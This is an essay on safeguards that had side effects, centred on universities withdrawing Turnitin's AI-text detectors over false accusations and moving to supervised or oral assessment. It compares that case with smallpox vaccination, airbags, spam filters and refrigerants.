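The United States had its last smallpox outbreak in 1949 but vaccinated about 14 million people in 1968, nine of whom died of complications from the vaccine. It ended routine vaccination in 1972, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

Stopping smallpox vaccination had a side effect too. The vaccine protects against mpox, a related disease, so fewer people had any immunity when mpox spread around the world in 2022. But governments still had stocks of the vaccine and could offer it to the people most at risk.

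### Universities that switched off their detectors

Britain could stop vaccinating because the target risk had almost gone, but universities are withdrawing AI detectors while students' use of AI is still growing. According to *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026), Turnitin reported that 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 contained some AI text, and that in 10% of submissions more than 80% of the text was AI-written. These figures come from Turnitin's own detector, and some of that AI use was probably permitted.

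The University of Waterloo in Canada switched off Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research on unreliability and on bias against students whose first language is not English, and the price, which the university pays in US dollars. In the university's own tests, the tool more than once labelled human writing as 100% AI-generated. Without the number of texts tested, this doesn't give a false positive rate. Waterloo also concluded that no product on the market could effectively identify AI text. The best detectors usually catch unedited AI text, so the conclusion is too strong for that kind of text, but it is close to what the Notre Dame researchers found for humanized text.

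Curtin University in Australia also stopped using Turnitin's AI-detection tool on all its campuses on 1 January 2026. Its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) presents the change as a way to foster "trust and clarity" and recommends that students use Grammarly's Authorship function. Curtin replaced a tool that could falsely accuse students with one that records how they write, which creates privacy problems.

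Washington State University cancelled its Turnitin AI detector in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, vice provost Davis (2026) told instructors that the university had run 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in autumn 2024, so a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. Like Vanderbilt's figure, this was an estimate, not a count of actual errors.

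The university's hearing boards supplied better evidence. Between 2023 and 2025, they found students "not responsible" in a third of their cases about improper AI use because the detector's result was the only evidence. Some of those students may well have used AI, so this doesn't mean that a third were innocent. University policy already barred cases that relied on a detector alone, but instructors kept bringing them. The boards prevented the penalties, but each student still had to go through a hearing.

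Davis also pointed out that students couldn't see the detector's report before their instructors did, so they had no chance to raise a problem first. Sending students' work to an outside company also created legal risks over privacy and intellectual property.

### The objections at Washington State

Instructors learned of the cancellation mid-semester. A faculty forum post, published with a reply as the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, asked why nobody had consulted them. Some had used a flag only as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier work. The university already prohibited using a detector as the only evidence, and they objected that it had cancelled the tool because of this prohibited use.

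Instructors still brought such cases under the prohibition, according to the hearing figures, which answers part of this objection. But the figures are not evidence that careful instructors were misusing the tool. Those instructors had more work without the detector, especially in writing-heavy online courses, where supervised assessment is hard to arrange. They also noted that the university was buying more AI products and encouraging their use while offering little help in identifying misuse.

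Davis had written that students felt growing distress and anger over false accusations. The forum poster asked how the university had collected that information and how representative it was. The reply mentioned complaints to the student conduct office but gave no numbers. It also explained that the timing depended on the subscription renewal date and acknowledged that instructors should have had more notice.

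Cancelling a detector does not stop instructors from suspecting students. Davis cited research in which even experts at recognising AI text wrongly flagged human writing at least 4% of the time, more often than Turnitin is supposed to. At that rate, instructors judging all 148,547 assessments would wrongly suspect about 5,900. The real number would be lower because they would not scrutinise every essay so closely. Still, the risk of such errors helps explain why Washington State also told instructors that suspicion alone was not enough to find a student responsible.

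### After the detector is gone

Australian Catholic University (ACU) switched off its detector earlier, on 17 March 2025. ACU's *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025) called this a pilot. Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, based on internal documents, that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them concerning AI. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs. Staff had also asked students for their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

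ACU called the reported figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and AI accounted for about half of confirmed breaches. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the documents. If 90 of every 100 referrals concerned AI and the university dismissed 25, then at least 65 of the remaining 75 concerned AI, which is far more than half. Unfinished cases might explain some of the difference, but one of the figures is probably wrong.

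Students remained anxious after the detector was removed. In September 2025, one complained on social media about an accusation that AI had made up a heart rate in an assignment. Posts like this show that accusations continued without the software, but not whether they became more or less common.

None of the notices from Waterloo, Curtin or Washington State includes a plan to measure cheating or false accusations afterwards. In January 2026, the University of Waterloo announced in *Access to Academic Integrity Resources for Instructors and Students* (2026) that it had closed its Academic Integrity Office and would move the office's resources for instructors to a teaching support unit. The announcement does not link the closure to the detector, but a university that closes such an office needs to assign someone else to count cases.

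More universities have since decided to withdraw. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will no longer treat probability scores as evidence of misconduct, according to CNA's *NTU to stop using 'fundamentally unreliable' AI detector from 2027* (2026). Luckhurst (2026) reports in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* that Newcastle and Westminster are joining Southampton in leaving Turnitin altogether. Newcastle objected to possible AI uses of student and staff data. Westminster is leaving because the plagiarism checker did little against AI-written coursework and the detectors risked false positives. Leaving Turnitin solves more problems than switching off its AI detector, but universities that leave also lose its check for copying from published work and other students.

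### Supervised exams, oral defences and graded drafts

The University of New England in Australia switched off its AI detector on 18 February 2026 because it had redesigned its assessments. Students may now use AI without restriction in "Learning Tasks", which removes the rule that the university couldn't enforce. "Assurance Tasks" take place under controlled conditions, where supervision replaces the detector.

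British regulators have also been moving towards supervised assessment. In *Making AI work for students* (2026), the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, presents research it carried out with Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching. Between June and September 2026, they spoke to more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. They found that students could often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without having the knowledge it was meant to test, and that universities usually couldn't tell whether a student had followed their AI rules. The regulator concluded that secure assessments would often be the most effective. The research describes people's experiences, but it did not compare how much students learned or cheated under different kinds of assessment.

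The share of students whose assessment had changed because of AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 65% in 2026, according to surveys cited in *The Perfect Storm* (2026), a report by the Quality Assurance Agency, which reviews UK universities. Staff told the agency that oral exams, graded drafts and similar methods took much more time to design, run and mark. They also struggled to find rooms large enough for in-person exams. The agency didn't say how many hours the methods took, but an invented course of 300 students shows how the time might compare.

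| Assessment | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Essay, marked in 20 minutes | 100 |
| Essay and two drafts, each draft marked in 10 minutes | 200 |
| Essay and a 20-minute oral defence before two examiners | 300 |
| Essay, with an oral defence for a random tenth of students | 120 |
| Two-hour exam, marked in 20 minutes, with one invigilator for every 30 students | 120 |

With random selection, the university would have to hold far fewer oral defences. A student who had AI write ten essays would still have about a 65% chance of having to defend at least one. Being called would not be an accusation, because students would be chosen by chance. But the university would still need a fair way to judge a nervous student who wrote the essay but explained it badly.

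Graded drafts have a different weakness, since a language model can write them too. They also make assessment more continuous. In the agency's discussions, staff worried about anxiety and a culture of surveillance, and some students felt that such assessment checked whether they had cheated instead of letting them show what they had learned.

Oral exams can shut out students whom an essay would have assessed fairly. *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind* (2026), by Morgan, a researcher and law student, cites a case that followed the death of Natasha Abrahart, a physics student at the University of Bristol. The university argued that its oral assessments were a competence standard, which British equality law does not require universities to adjust for disabled students. The County Court disagreed, and the High Court upheld its finding in 2024. Universities can set a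 standard of knowledge, but they must make reasonable adjustments to how they test it.

At least one in five UK students who lived in Britain before university reports a disability, so a course that moves entirely to oral defences may need to offer many alternatives. Morgan adds that AI can help students with dyslexia or ADHD organise their own arguments. A supervised exam that bans AI removes that help along with the cheating, unless the university permits AI as an adjustment.

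Exams also leave out part of what an essay tests. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost objects that pen-and-paper exams are a poor test of students' skills. The objection is strong for courses that teach research and long-form writing, which don't fit in a two-hour exam, but weaker for courses that mainly teach facts and methods.

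Morgan prefers the University of Sydney's "two-lane" system, which combines secure assessments with open ones in which students are expected to learn with AI. The university then judges whether the programme as a whole gives enough evidence of what the student can do. If a degree has 40 assignments and ten are secure, the university pays for supervision and adjustments ten times instead of 40. Students can still avoid learning in the other 30, but they would have to show their knowledge in the secure ones. Whether ten are enough depends on how well they cover the degree.

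### Airbags

Airbags had a much better record for drivers than for passengers. By 1997, driver-side airbags in the United States had saved about 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or 79 lives saved for each death, according to government figures that Wiener cites. The ratio for passenger airbags was about five to one, based on the figures in the previous section. Early airbags had to inflate hard enough to protect an unbelted adult, which made them dangerous to a child sitting close to the dashboard.

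In 1997 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), changed its airbag tests so that carmakers could make the bags inflate with less force. It also allowed some owners to have an off switch fitted. Wiener saw both changes as moves along the existing risk protection frontier, because a weaker or disconnected bag would kill fewer children but might save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag would push the frontier outward by reducing the risk to one group without increasing the risk to the other.

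In 2000, NHTSA required airbags that adjust to the passenger, and carmakers phased them in from 2003 to 2006. Sensors estimate the passenger's weight, and the system can switch the bag off or inflate it more gently. NHTSA also added tests with dummies the size of small women and young children, so that carmakers could no longer meet the standard by protecting only an average man.

NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. Nearly 90% of those deaths were in vehicles made before 1998, so the danger fell sharply when the weaker bags arrived, before most cars had the sensors. Parents had also begun putting children in the back seat, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new designs. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017.

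Later airbags caused a new kind of harm. The manufacturer Takata used a propellant that could degrade in heat and humidity, so the metal inflator sometimes burst and threw fragments at the people in the car. At least 28 people died in the United States, and carmakers recalled about 67 million inflators. The defect was unrelated to the sensors and killed far fewer people than airbags had saved, but a regulator that measured only the danger to children would have missed it.

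### Spam filters

Bill Gates predicted in January 2004 that spam would be solved within two years. Filters had recently improved a lot by learning which words were common in spam and which were common in ordinary mail. Spammers responded by adding harmless words to their messages and putting the advertisements in pictures, so filters then needed a way to read text in images.

According to Google's own figures from 2015, less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam, and fewer than one in 2,000 wanted messages went to the spam folder. At that rate, someone who receives 20 wanted messages a day would have up to four a year sent to spam. Most could be recovered, though a job offer found a month late may be worthless. A message that the mail server refuses is harder to recover, because the recipient never sees it.

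Some providers also blocked servers that had sent a lot of spam, which also stopped mail from innocent people who used them. To tell these people from spammers, email engineers developed standards for authenticating senders. Under SPF, the owner of a domain lists the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature. DMARC lets the owner ask other providers to reject mail that fails these checks.

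Email authentication blocked some legitimate mail. In April 2014 Yahoo asked other providers to reject any message that showed a Yahoo sender address but failed the DMARC check. Mailing lists forward each member's message from their own server, often after editing it, so their copies of Yahoo users' messages failed the check. Other providers rejected those copies, and some lists automatically removed subscribers whose providers had rejected the messages. Lists had to replace the sender's address with their own, which made it harder to see who had written a message and to reply privately. Engineers later published another standard, ARC, to carry authentication results through forwarding.

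Google and Yahoo began requiring large senders to authenticate their email in 2024, and Google reported a 65% drop in unauthenticated mail to Gmail that year. But spammers can authenticate domains they register themselves. Because the checks only verify where a message came from, filters are still needed to detect unwanted mail.

This chain of fixes continues because stopping would let the spam back in. The filtering is still worthwhile, because most errors do little harm and providers learn of many of them when users move messages out of the spam folder or report spam in the inbox. Developers of essay detectors rarely get such corrections, because often nobody finds out whether a student who denies using AI is telling the truth.

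### Refrigerants

Early refrigerators used toxic or flammable gases such as ammonia and methyl chloride. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were nonflammable and not toxic in ordinary use. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs.

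Manufacturers moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but do warm the climate. Over 100 years, a kilogram of CFC-12, once the standard gas in car air conditioning, causes about 10,900 times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The figure for its replacement, HFC-134a, is about 1,430. The replacement thus reduced both harms for each kilogram released. HFCs became a growing climate problem because the world was using much more cooling. In 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs too, in the Kigali Amendment.

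Many new cars use HFO-1234yf, which causes less warming than the same amount of carbon dioxide. It is mildly flammable, and in the air it turns into trifluoroacetic acid, which lasts for a very long time and accumulates in water. The acid's known effects at present concentrations seem small, but it would be very hard to remove if later research found serious ones. This chain of fixes may have replaced a well-measured harm with one of uncertain size.

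Some manufacturers have gone back to older kinds of refrigerant that were once rejected, which lets them avoid another new chemical. Many household refrigerators now use isobutane, which is flammable but has little effect on the climate. Because of better engineering, a modern refrigerator needs so little of it, and seals it so well, that the fire risk is small.

### Why the endings differ

These cases were chosen for their contrasts, so they can't show how common each ending is. Famous cases also tend to involve a dramatic harm or a successful repair, while historians may never study a safeguard that does slightly more harm than good. The table lists three differences that might explain the endings, but five cases are too few to separate the effects of each.

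| Safeguard | Who could see the side effects | Does an opponent adapt? | Could people do without it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccine | Doctors and health officials | No | Yes, once the virus was rare | Withdrawal |
| AI-text detectors | Accused students and hearing boards, in part | Yes | Yes, with other assessments | Withdrawal by some universities |
| Airbags | Crash investigators | No | Only by giving up protection | Redesign |
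| Spam filters | Users, for mail they can find | Yes | Hardly | Permanent upkeep |
| CFCs and their successors | Atmospheric scientists, decades later | No | Hardly | Repeated substitution |

Visible harm seems to have made correction faster. Crash investigators could often tell when an airbag had killed a child in a minor collision, and weaker bags followed within a few years of the first reports. CFCs were in use for more than 40 years before anyone suspected them of damaging the ozone layer, because the damage happened high in the atmosphere and no single refrigerator caused a noticeable part of it.

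Someone also has to be responsible for counting both the benefits and the harms. NHTSA recorded both the lives saved and the people killed, so it could compare them and order a redesign. At Washington State, the hearing boards knew how many cases had collapsed and instructors knew how much work the detector saved them, but neither group had both figures.

A fix is much less likely to last when an opponent adapts to it. A good airbag design keeps working because a child in the front seat doesn't study the sensors to get around them, as spammers and makers of humanizers do with filters and detectors. Updates are worthwhile for email providers because each one protects a huge number of people and a mistake usually does little harm. A university pays for its detector's updates through the licence, but most of the harm from mistakes falls on the students who are wrongly accused.

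How easily a safeguard can be removed depends partly on whether it needs a substitute. Food still had to be kept cold, so manufacturers could give up CFCs only by finding replacements. Universities can remove a detector more easily, and in stages. Washington State could have kept the detector in a random half of its departments for another year, as in the experiment described earlier. That would have cost more money and left some students exposed to false flags, but it would have given other universities evidence they still lack.
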